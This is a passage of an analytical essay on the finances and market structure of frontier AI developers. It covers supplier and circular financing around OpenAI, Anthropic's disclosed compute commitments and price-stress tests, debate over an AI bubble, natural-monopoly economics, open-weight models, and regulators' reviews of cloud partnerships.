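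Sovereign funds, which invest a state's money, are another source of capital. MGX of Abu Dhabi, for example, joined OpenAI's November funding round. These funds can often wait longer for a profit than private investors, which suits developers that are still losing money.

### OpenAI's February 2026 round

Supplier financing is the most disputed source of money. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Amazon and Nvidia, which account for 73% of the money, sell computing equipment or services that OpenAI needs. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would use 5 GW of capacity with Nvidia, more than two and a half times its total capacity at the end of 2025.

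The money can travel in a circle:

1. Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI.
2. OpenAI uses the cash to rent compute from a cloud company.
3. The cloud company buys servers containing Nvidia chips.
4. Nvidia records the sale and can invest the proceeds in OpenAI or another customer.

The money Amazon invests in OpenAI can return to it more directly, because OpenAI rents compute from Amazon. Of its $50 billion investment, Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion first and the other $35 billion when OpenAI met certain conditions, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

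Nvidia has changed the way it supports OpenAI several times. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI's data centres, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said this was "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). The plan shrank to the $30 billion share purchase, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Reports emerged in July that Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data centre. In August Nvidia signed a guarantee for $105 billion, according to Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?*, an online tracker of such deals. Nvidia puts up no cash at the start and has to pay only if OpenAI doesn't, while the guarantee lets the landlord borrow more cheaply.

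### When supplier financing is ordinary credit

Lending to customers is a normal way to sell expensive equipment. Aircraft makers help airlines buy planes, and the airlines repay them from ticket sales. Supplier financing for AI is much the same if people eventually pay the developer enough to cover its computing costs. The financing inflates apparent demand when a developer could not have placed the order without the supplier's money and is unlikely to earn it back. Chip sales then rise, and investors may take this as evidence that the public wants more AI.

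The arrangement can make a supplier's profits look better than they are. Suppose a chip costs its maker a quarter of the selling price. The maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the maker's chips. The maker spends $2.5 billion making the chips and reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion. It also owns $10 billion of the developer's shares. If the developer fails and the shares become worthless, the maker loses the $7.5 billion profit and the $2.5 billion it spent on the chips.

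OpenAI falls somewhere between these two cases. It has many paying customers, but Epoch AI expected it to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, which was more than its revenue. Nvidia's $30 billion investment and the first $15 billion of Amazon's would pay for 90% of that compute. OpenAI had other investors too, but it would surely have ordered less without its suppliers' money.

In *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*, Zitron (2026), a critic of the AI industry, rejects the common reply that the cloud companies' AI sales are supported by a large group of other customers. Nvidia's accounts put a rough limit on how much of its demand comes from its purchases of shares in customers. Francis puts these stakes at $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier and slightly more than Nvidia's revenue of $96.2 billion that quarter. Even if Nvidia had paid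 the full $99 billion in a single year and every dollar had come back as orders, it would equal about a quarter of annual sales. Some of the $99 billion is probably a rise in share prices, which would make the true share of sales lower. However, the $99 billion excludes guarantees, which support further sales.

### Oracle's borrowing for OpenAI

Oracle, which is much smaller than Amazon or Google, is borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI. The two companies have more than 5 GW of capacity under development and plan to use over 2 million chips.

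At the end of October Oracle promised to limit its new fundraising for the financial years 2027 to 2030 to $20 billion, half from shares and half from debt. It raised nearly all of that within days. It sold 86 million shares at $116 for about $9.9 billion and raised another $10 billion from bonds, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The bonds pay between 7% and 8.65%, or $700 million to $865 million a year in interest. Oracle said on 20 November that it had secured all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract.

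But $20 billion would not cover even the 2 million chips, which would cost $60 billion at $30,000 each. Oracle expects suppliers to provide credit and customers to pay in advance or bring their own hardware. These arrangements reduce Oracle's borrowing by moving the cost to its suppliers and customers. If OpenAI pays in advance, for example, it first has to raise the money from its own investors.

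Oracle expects to bring in more cash than it spends by the first half of 2028, and to bring in at least $30 billion more than it spends in the financial year ending in May 2029. This forecast leaves little room for OpenAI to pay late. Oracle owes its bondholders interest whether or not OpenAI pays on time, and some of the bonds run until 2046, long after the present chips will have worn out or become obsolete.

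### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's agreements are easier to examine because it had to describe them before selling shares to the public. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus of 26 October, described individual contracts but left the total blank. Journalists added up different parts and reached very different totals.

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ in what they include. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) gives both a narrow and a wide total. Forlini (2026) includes capacity for later years in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, while Tully adds up seven contracts for services and equipment. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) adds the value of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic gave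 its own total in an amended filing on 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $475bn | Cloud purchases from Amazon, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and smaller firms | Kahn |
| $542–567bn | $417bn of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus an estimated $125–150bn for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
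| $630bn | Seven contracts for computing services and leased equipment | Tully |
| up to $750bn | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
| about $800bn | Cloud purchases plus $321.4bn of leases not yet started | Sum of figures from Kahn and Global Data Center Hub |
| $895.4bn | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September | EconoTimes |

Anthropic agreed to spend $389.9 billion of the $475 billion under its four largest cloud contracts: $120.5 billion with SpaceX, $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. The amended filing raised Google's figure to $121.3 billion. The $895.4 billion excludes a further $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed price.

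About $447.5 billion of Anthropic's commitments is due by the end of 2030, an average of $105 billion a year, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would come to $68 billion over a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion of commitments due in the twelve months to September 2027. The company also has to pay its staff and other costs.

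At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That alone could pay the next year's commitments twice over, but not all the bills to 2030.

Much of the money is due whether or not Anthropic uses the compute. Its contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon set minimum spending, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Under the Google and Amazon contracts, if Anthropic has agreed to spend $10 billion and uses only $6 billion of compute, it generally still owes the other $4 billion. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and does not fix the breach. By Tully's count, Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of the $630 billion.

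Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments. Usage-based charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, less than one quarter's sales. It offers businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

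### The SpaceX contracts and Anthropic's own data centres

SpaceX's $120.5 billion is the least certain of the large amounts. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December 2026. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as it spent on all compute in the third quarter. Either company can end one agreement with 90 days' notice after January 2027, and the other after March. If both agreements ended at the end of May 2027, payments from December onwards would total no more than $18.6 billion, less than a sixth of the $120.5 billion.

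The terms have already changed. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX said in June that the payments were $1.25 billion a month and that notice could first be given in about August. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said SpaceX had asked for the short contract.

Anthropic and SpaceX now depend heavily on each other. SpaceX received $5.03 billion, 34.5% of its revenue, from one unnamed customer in the third quarter, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the same quarter. The amounts are very close, but neither company has confirmed that they are the same payments. SpaceX, which makes rival models, could cut off much of Anthropic's computing power at three months' notice, though it could lose about a third of its revenue if the arrangement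 ended.

Short-term compute is also expensive. Its cost and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations were the main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

Anthropic hopes to replace this compute through a plan called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power, provide the buildings and run the sites, and Anthropic will lease the chips in them. The rent for the first chips is $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its partners carry the building costs on their own balance sheets, and they can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay them.

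This plan depends on many other companies getting loans. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are in agreements that can be ended or that still need a supplier to find money, premises or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of its agreement with Lambda, a small cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to lease a building. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion is due after September 2027, and SpaceX could withdraw several months before that date. If lenders lose confidence in AI before September 2027, Anthropic might owe less but also have too little compute.

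### Suppliers that are also investors, customers and rivals

Several suppliers have put money into Anthropic and have agreed to put in more if it meets certain conditions.

| Company | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Money provided | Further money available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn by July 2033 | $10bn of shares in 2026 | up to $20bn |
| Amazon | $110bn by April 2036 | $5bn of shares in 2026, and $6.2bn of older loans | up to $15bn |
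| Broadcom | Rent on leased equipment | | up to $42bn, to help pay the rent |

Google's $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, so it resembles ordinary vendor credit in that Google is lending against Anthropic's sales to others. But Google can delay payment if revenue falls short, which is when Anthropic would need the money most. Amazon releases its $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under their agreements, regardless of how much Anthropic earns from that capacity.

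Amazon can also recover its older loans to Anthropic without receiving cash. It is both a supplier and a customer of Anthropic, so when the loans fall due it can deduct what Anthropic owes from its own bill. Google and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models. Microsoft, which has a minimum contract of its own, owns shares in Anthropic as well.

All three companies also develop or sell rival AI products. Anthropic warned investors that the three might put their own compute needs first, and might learn things about its business that help them compete. Anthropic uses chips from several makers and has spent years on software that moves work between them, so no single supplier can easily shut it down. Ownership limits of 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google restrict their influence as shareholders, though each company can waive its own limit.

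Anthropic also arranged to raise more money from suppliers alongside its stock-market listing. The $26 billion share sale is separate from the listing and subject to conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026). *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO, $1.4 Trillion* (Parekh, 2026) identifies the buyers as companies in the AI chip supply chain.

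### How far could prices fall?

Anthropic's second quarter offers a simple way to test how safe these arrangements are. It had $11.6 billion of revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, so it earned about $2.10 for every dollar of compute. Suppose a price war forces it to charge less while customers use exactly as much as before:

new ratio = revenue × (1 − price fall) ÷ compute cost

A 40% price fall reduces revenue from $11.6 billion to $6.96 billion, and the ratio of revenue to compute costs to 1.2. Revenue no longer covers the $5.6 billion compute cost once prices fall by about 52%.

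The third quarter was weaker. Revenue rose 47% to $16.96 billion, but compute costs rose 77% to $9.86 billion.

| Price fall, with the same use | Ratio, second quarter | Ratio, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.07 | 1.72 |
| 20% | 1.66 | 1.38 |
| 40% | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| 52% | 0.99 | 0.83 |

On the third-quarter figures, a fall of 42% would remove the margin over compute. Part of this weakness may be temporary, because the ratio would have stayed at 2.07 if long-term contracts had supplied the $5 billion of short-term compute for a third less.

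Anthropic would lose money long before revenue fell below the cost of compute, because it has other expenses. Its second-quarter operating profit was 8.4% of revenue, so an 8.4% fall in prices would have eliminated that profit. Price cuts have been smaller so far. Discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3% of what it would otherwise have been.

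The test is somewhat harsh, since customers usually buy more when prices fall. After a 40% cut, Anthropic would need 67% more use to earn the same revenue. It could meet that demand with its existing chips if it made its models efficient enough. Otherwise it would need more compute, and the ratio would still fall. Losing customers would be just as damaging as a price cut. If half of them left, Anthropic would still owe most of its compute bill because of the minimum payments.

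Fast revenue growth could also make the commitments affordable. Cape Fear Advisors calculated revenue for the four quarters after September in two cases. If growth continues at the third-quarter rate, revenue would be $193.6 billion, or 2.8 times the $69.8 billion of commitments due over the same year. If growth keeps slowing, revenue would be $81.7 billion, only 1.2 times the commitments, and the contracts would be a serious strain.

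### The argument over a bubble

People often use "bubble" for any price that has risen quickly. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, use a stricter definition, in which the price of an asset has two parts:

price = value of expected future cash + bubble component

The bubble component is the extra amount people pay because they expect to resell for more. In a simple model, it has to grow at the rate of return investors want. If they want 10%, a bubble component of $100 billion has to reach $110 billion a year later. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe the rest of the price, which depends on AI revenue in the 2030s.

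The first reason to suspect a bubble is the amount of revenue the spending requires. Francis cites the consultancy Bain's estimate that the building boom needs an AI market of $6 trillion a year by 2031, while today's uses would provide between $1.2 trillion and $1.8 trillion. Six trillion dollars is about 50 times the combined annual sales of OpenAI and Anthropic at their autumn rates, though those two companies are only part of the market. Investors have also become more cautious, as OpenAI's slow fundraising and Anthropic's lower-than-expected valuation show.

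The financing could make a downturn worse. The Fed used the term "circular financing" for the loans, guarantees and share purchases that link hyperscalers and chip makers to smaller firms. It warned that the large companies could lose far more in a downturn than one would expect from the debts on their accounts. It also expects AI investment, perhaps soon, to grow faster than telecommunications investment did in the 1990s. In that boom, equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to telephone companies, many of which later went bankrupt.

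People who deny there is a bubble can point to sales. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. A measure reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) suggests that customers who were already paying in September 2025 were spending about nine times as much. The dot-com companies of 1999 often had few customers, whereas AI developers have had trouble finding enough chips to serve theirs. The Fed noted that American shares had become cheaper relative to expected profits over the past year, though they were still expensive by historical standards.

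Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, which also suggests strong demand. But OpenAI and Anthropic most likely caused the rise, and both were spending money from investors as well as from customers.

The two sides also disagree about how long chips last. If companies buy $500 billion of servers in a year, depreciation reduces their profits by $83 billion a year if the servers last six years, as Google assumes, or by $167 billion a year if they last only three. With a shorter life, many data centres that appear profitable would lose money.

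Running an old chip is cheap. OpenAI uses an average of about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, which costs about 9 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renters paid at least $1.50 an hour for that much compute in 2024. Even if the rent fell by 90%, to 15 cents, the owner would earn 6 cents an hour more by keeping the chip on than by switching it off. This supports the view that chips can stay useful for six years or longer. But 6 cents an hour is about $500 a year, far too little to repay a chip that cost tens of thousands of dollars. And where electricity is scarce, an owner may scrap a working chip because a new one can do several times as much with the same power.

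Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts. They see the greatest risk in speculative data centres, software firms with thin profits and private developers with very high valuations, and more solid value in the large infrastructure companies. Assessing each part separately makes sense, but circular financing links them. Nvidia's profits are solid only if its customers can keep buying, and some of those customers rely on Nvidia's money or guarantees. Wang and Chen were writing in May, before Nvidia signed its $105 billion guarantee.

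There is strong evidence that people want AI and are willing to pay for it, but much weaker evidence that they will pay enough, soon enough, to cover the contracts companies have already signed. A modest slowdown could bankrupt some borrowers even if AI remained just as useful.

### Who would hold the compute after a crash

A financial crash would not destroy the chips. It would change who owns them and who can use them, depending on the contract.

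If OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company would lose the rental income but keep the machines. It could rent them to other customers or use them for its own models. Google would be especially well placed because it has Gemini, its own chips and an advertising business that doesn't depend on AI customers. SpaceX could also take back its chips and use them for Grok.

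If smaller cloud firms and special-purpose companies defaulted, their chips would often pass to lenders, which have little use for them and would try to rent them to a new customer or sell them. If many lenders sold at once, chip prices would fall, and other loans secured on chips would become riskier. Chip makers that had guaranteed resale values would have to cover the shortfall, so Nvidia could face large payments just as its sales were falling.

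In a crash, the buyers would be those who still had cash, probably the hyperscalers and perhaps some sovereign funds. The hyperscalers already own most of the world's AI compute, and their share would probably grow. One of them might also take over a failed developer's models and staff, and would then decide how those models behave.

Meanwhile, more organisations might use compute, because renting it would become much cheaper. After the telecommunications crash, new owners bought fibre-optic cables at low prices, and internet companies benefited for decades. Universities, start-ups and makers of open-weight models could benefit similarly from cheap chips, but only for a few years, until the chips wore out. These groups would then depend again on whoever could afford to replace the chips.

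## Whether high costs leave only a few developers

The number of frontier developers could shrink even without a crash, because each has to spend billions of dollars on research before customers pay for the result. A company with more customers can spread that cost over more sales.

### Why the largest seller has the lowest costs

Let F be a developer's fixed cost, which stays the same however much it sells, and c the cost of running its model for one more job. If it sells q jobs:

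average cost = F/q + c

Suppose developers A and B each spend $6 billion a year on research, and each job costs $2 to run.

| Developer | Jobs sold | Research cost per job | Running cost per job | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 billion | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| B | 2 billion | $3 | $2 | $5 |

At $4 a job, A makes a profit of $6 billion and B loses $2 billion, even if their models are equally good. Together they spend $28 billion on 8 billion jobs, which one developer could do for $22 billion. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply it more cheaply than two or more can.

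Both developers can also lose money. If customers see no difference between the models, each developer gains by slightly undercutting the other, until the price falls to $2 and neither recovers its $6 billion. The market was close to this in September 2024, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic analysis of the companies that make large general-purpose models. Many observers thought at the time that the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

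A growing market might seem to make room for more companies. In a common textbook model, N equal firms compete for customers who spend S in total. Each firm has 1/N of the sales and keeps a margin of 1/N on them, so it has S/N² left to pay its fixed cost. New firms enter until this only just covers F:

N = √(S/F)

If customers spend $100 billion and F is $1 billion, there is room for 10 firms. If spending grows to $400 billion, there is room for 20.

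The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why a bigger market often doesn't make room for more firms. When a better product wins many customers, firms compete by spending on quality, and a bigger market makes it worth spending more. If the market's growth to $400 billion raises each firm's fixed cost to $4 billion, there is still room for only 10 firms.

The number of firms then depends on how much quality the money buys. In the simplest version of Sutton's model, the number in a very large market settles where

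(N − 1)²/N = γ/2

Here γ is the percentage by which a firm must raise its fixed spending to make its product 1% more valuable to customers. If γ is 2, N is about 2.6, so there is room for two firms. If γ is 9, there is room for six. The size of the market does not appear in the formula. More firms survive when γ is high, because outspending rivals then improves a firm's product less. AI developers usually need much more compute for each further improvement, which suggests a high γ, but a small improvement can be worth a lot to customers if it lets an agent finish a job, which would lower γ. Nobody has a good measurement of γ for AI.

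The industry's short history fits Sutton's account fairly well. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the generative AI market was worth $3 billion in 2023. By the autumn of 2026, sales at OpenAI and Anthropic alone were running at well over $100 billion a year. Yet the top five developers in Korinek and Vipra's September 2024 ranking were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Epoch AI lists the same five as the frontier developers with the most compute at the end of 2025. The two lists measure different things, and two years is a short time, but the market grew roughly fortyfold without many new leaders emerging.

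### How a market could tip

Korinek and Vipra expect economies of scope as well as scale. One model can check code, edit text and plan a holiday, so a developer can spread its research costs over many industries. Adapting the model to a new use costs much less than making it.

Costs like these could make the market tip, as happened with some online platforms in the early 2000s. Many companies entered, lost money for years and fought for customers, until one or a few survived and could charge what they liked. Korinek and Vipra compare the forces behind that pattern with those in AI:

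- Economies of scale and scope are similarly large, but the cost of a leading AI model has risen much faster than the cost of running a platform did.
- Network effects are much weaker. A social network is more useful when one's friends join, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up.
- Data from users helps to improve models, though it is not the main source of progress. A lagging developer may even benefit more from extra data than the leader does, if the leader already has plenty.
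- Habit protects the leader in both cases, because many users never try a competitor.

AI also has a feedback loop that platforms lacked, in which better models speed up a developer's own research. The evidence for this loop is uneven, but it is the factor most likely to produce a single winner, because other developers could not catch up simply by matching the leader's current spending.

Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or revenue would grow faster. If costs grow faster, a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. So far revenue has grown faster, at least for Anthropic. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold and its compute costs 3.8-fold. Anthropic paid for much of the earlier compute in anticipation of future sales, so its revenue may not keep outgrowing its costs.

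Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, could also reduce competition. A cloud company that makes its own model could refuse compute to other developers, charge them more, or give its own model the best place in its office software. Korinek and Vipra also see benefits. If a chip maker, a cloud company and a developer each add a profit margin, customers pay all three margins, whereas a company that does all three jobs can charge less. Integration also makes building a specialised data centre less risky, because the owner need not worry that its only customer will leave.

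Their main example in 2024 was Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. They warned that Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI while developing its own models. OpenAI has since rented compute from Oracle and Amazon as well. Microsoft's exclusive position lasted only until OpenAI could raise enough money to attract other suppliers, which a smaller developer might not have been able to do.

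### What research and serving cost Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test of the natural-monopoly argument. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and had revenue of $16.286 billion. Less than a third of that spending went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

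Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives Anthropic's margin as 85%. If that is the share of first-half revenue left after paying to serve customers, serving them cost about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill. Research would then have used the other $6.5 billion.

Press accounts have also put research compute at $9.7 billion and serving at $2.4 billion. The $2.4 billion fits, but the two figures add up to $12.1 billion, about $3.2 billion more than the whole compute bill. The $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay and other research expenses. Anthropic's total operating costs were about $17.0 billion, so a research budget of that size is possible. The serving figure may also understate the cost of running Claude because, as Epoch AI points out, cloud partners host the model too and share the revenue.

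On these estimates, Anthropic spent 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on research compute and 15 cents on serving. A smaller rival that charged the same prices and did the same amount of research would spend more:

| Rival's sales | Research compute per dollar of revenue | Serving compute per dollar of revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Anthropic's | $0.40 | $0.15 | $0.55 |
| Half | $0.80 | $0.15 | $0.95 |
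| A quarter | $1.60 | $0.15 | $1.75 |

A rival with a quarter of the sales would lose 75 cents on every dollar of sales before paying its staff. Anthropic itself was in a worse position in early 2025, when Parekh calculates that it spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, this had fallen to 48 cents. Investors covered the losses in between, and a newcomer would need investors at least as patient.

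### Whether agents weaken the case

Agents are costly to run, and high running costs reduce the advantage of size. If each job in the first example cost $20 to run instead of $2, A's average cost would be $21 and B's $23. B would be only 10% more expensive than A, rather than 67%.

The change at Anthropic looks much smaller. *半年亏损超800亿美元，Anthropic的钱被谁赚走了？* (刘, 2026) cites an internal forecast from early 2026 that put training at more than $12 billion and serving paying users at nearly $7 billion for the year. The forecast for 2027 was almost $23 billion and $16 billion, respectively. Serving would rise from about 37% of the combined cost to 41%. A rival with half the sales and the same training budget would pay 1.63 times as much per sale as Anthropic in 2026 and 1.59 times as much in 2027.

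The advantage shrinks so slowly because research spending grows too. When agents bring in more revenue, developers spend much of it on better models, as Sutton's theory predicts, and their researchers also use agents. Agents would weaken the natural-monopoly case much more if research spending levelled off while use kept growing. OpenAI may be closer to that point, since it split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025.

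Serving models also has some economies of scale. A developer needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day, and many of them would be idle at night without other work. Anthropic schedules training around those peaks to save money, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A company that only served other people's models would have fewer uses for its spare chips.

But growing quickly can raise costs, as it did when Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter. The simple formula assumes that c is the same for every seller, but when chips are scarce, the company that needs the most extra capacity may pay the highest price for it.

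### The lead keeps changing hands

No developer was pulling away from the others in 2024, which suggests that high costs had not yet decided a winner. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra first circulated their analysis, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a public ranking based on users' choices between pairs of answers. Users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to the fifth-ranked one only about 57% of the time. Google DeepMind took first place that summer, but OpenAI regained it within a week with a new release.

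Revenue has also shifted between developers. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, both selling OpenAI's models, had 69% of the market, and Anthropic's share was too small to be charted separately. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was selling more than OpenAI, although OpenAI had started first and had far more users. Anthropic then lost part of its growth when customers preferred OpenAI's Astra.

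More compute could still turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A developer short of chips may be unable to serve everyone who wants its model, even if that model is better. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic limited use at peak hours, and Axios reports that OpenAI responded by promising to double its own usage limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much compute. That is a reasonable choice if the customers come back, but it would be a poor one if a competitor could use the extra revenue and chips to build models that Anthropic could not match.

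Falling prices are more ambiguous evidence. OpenAI cut the price of text from its GPT-4 models by 92% in less than 18 months while improving them, and Anthropic's prices for agent work fell by about half between June and November 2026. Customers gain from this while it lasts. But price wars also came before the shake-outs among online platforms, and a company with a large advertising income can sell below cost for longer than one that has to raise money from investors. Outsiders find it hard to tell when a company is selling below cost to outlast its rivals, because a young company with high research costs may sell at a loss for ordinary reasons.

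### New entrants and open-weight models

xAI reached third place in the public ranking 17 months after Elon Musk founded it in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to pay enough could enter the market. xAI also had unusual help: Musk was already rich and owned X, a social network whose posts it could use for training.

Entering the industry costs far more than it did in 2023. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute that year, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at an annual rate about 90 times as high, according to figures from Josh You. A newcomer might spend less by copying published methods and avoiding other companies' mistakes. But it would have to hire experienced researchers away from the leading developers, usually by offering them more money, and many of them want to work where there is plenty of compute.

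Building a good model does not guarantee customers either. If Grok had attracted enough use to keep xAI's chips busy, SpaceX would have had less reason to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic. Several smaller developers gave up their independence much earlier. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.AI.

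Open-weight models put more pressure on leading developers than new entrants do. When a developer publishes a model, any cloud company can run it without paying for the research, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the frontier. A leading developer therefore has roughly that long to earn back its research costs before customers can get similar abilities at close to running cost.

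By the estimates above, that has been long enough for Anthropic to have $13.8 billion left after serving customers in the first half of 2026, about twice what it spent on research compute. If open-weight models caught up twice as fast, its margin would be much smaller, at least on sales to customers who did not need the best model.

*Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, describes how companies already use these models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the American company Fireworks runs it on servers in the United States, so customers can use it without sending their data to China. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi. This lets Cursor control its costs and its model's behaviour instead of relying entirely on Claude.

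Open-weight models still require capital. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, so few small businesses could run the model themselves. Higher rental prices would also make open-weight models more expensive to serve. Someone still has to pay for the research, too. Meta published its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising, and partly because its first one was too weak to sell. A developer that catches up with the leaders has less reason to give its models away. Chinese developers have published some of the leading open models, but they have much less compute than the American companies and face export rules on chips. These limits could widen the gap between open and closed models from months to years, though nobody could take back the models that people had already downloaded.

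### How easily customers can switch

According to Sacra, businesses often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release changes which model is better. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it could lose substantial revenue if a few of them moved their spending as Spellbook did.

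Switching models is easiest when a programmer's software only sends text to a model and receives text back. It gets harder once an agent has stored instructions, access to company files and a record of earlier work. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) lists data, workflows, security procedures and staff skills among the things a customer may have to change. Technical standards such as the Model Context Protocol can help. Anthropic created the protocol as a common way of connecting models to tools and data, and other developers have adopted it, so a company that connects its files this way can reuse much of the work with another model.

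Controlling distribution is probably the most effective way for a rich company to stop customers switching. Google can build Gemini into its search engine, office software, web browser and phones, and the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users by August 2026. Many of them will use it because it is already there. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and benefits from their habit of using it, though OpenAI doesn't own a phone operating system or a browser as widespread as Google's.

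Anthropic has to reach many of its customers through other companies. About $2.16 billion of its 2025 revenue, or 47%, came through Amazon's and Google's cloud marketplaces, and it paid them $351 million in distribution fees, about 16 cents per dollar of those sales. Large businesses like buying this way because they already have contracts with the cloud companies. Google could raise the fee or promote Gemini more heavily to the same customers, but that would harm Anthropic, which is both one of Google's investments and a large customer of its cloud business.

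A market with many models can have less competition than it appears to. Marciniak argues that products from several developers may all depend on the same cloud company, chip supplier or distributor. A customer who switches from Claude to Gemini changes developers, but Google may earn money from the chips in either case.

### What competition authorities have done

In July 2024 authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union issued a rare joint statement about competition in AI. They were worried about companies controlling chips and other essential inputs, large firms extending their power into new markets, and partnerships between cloud companies and developers.

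The US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the cloud companies had received rights to consultation and a share of revenue, as well as some exclusive terms. Developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their competitors. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

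Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same partnerships as possible mergers. In 2024 it decided that Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation under merger law. It reached the same decision about Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI.

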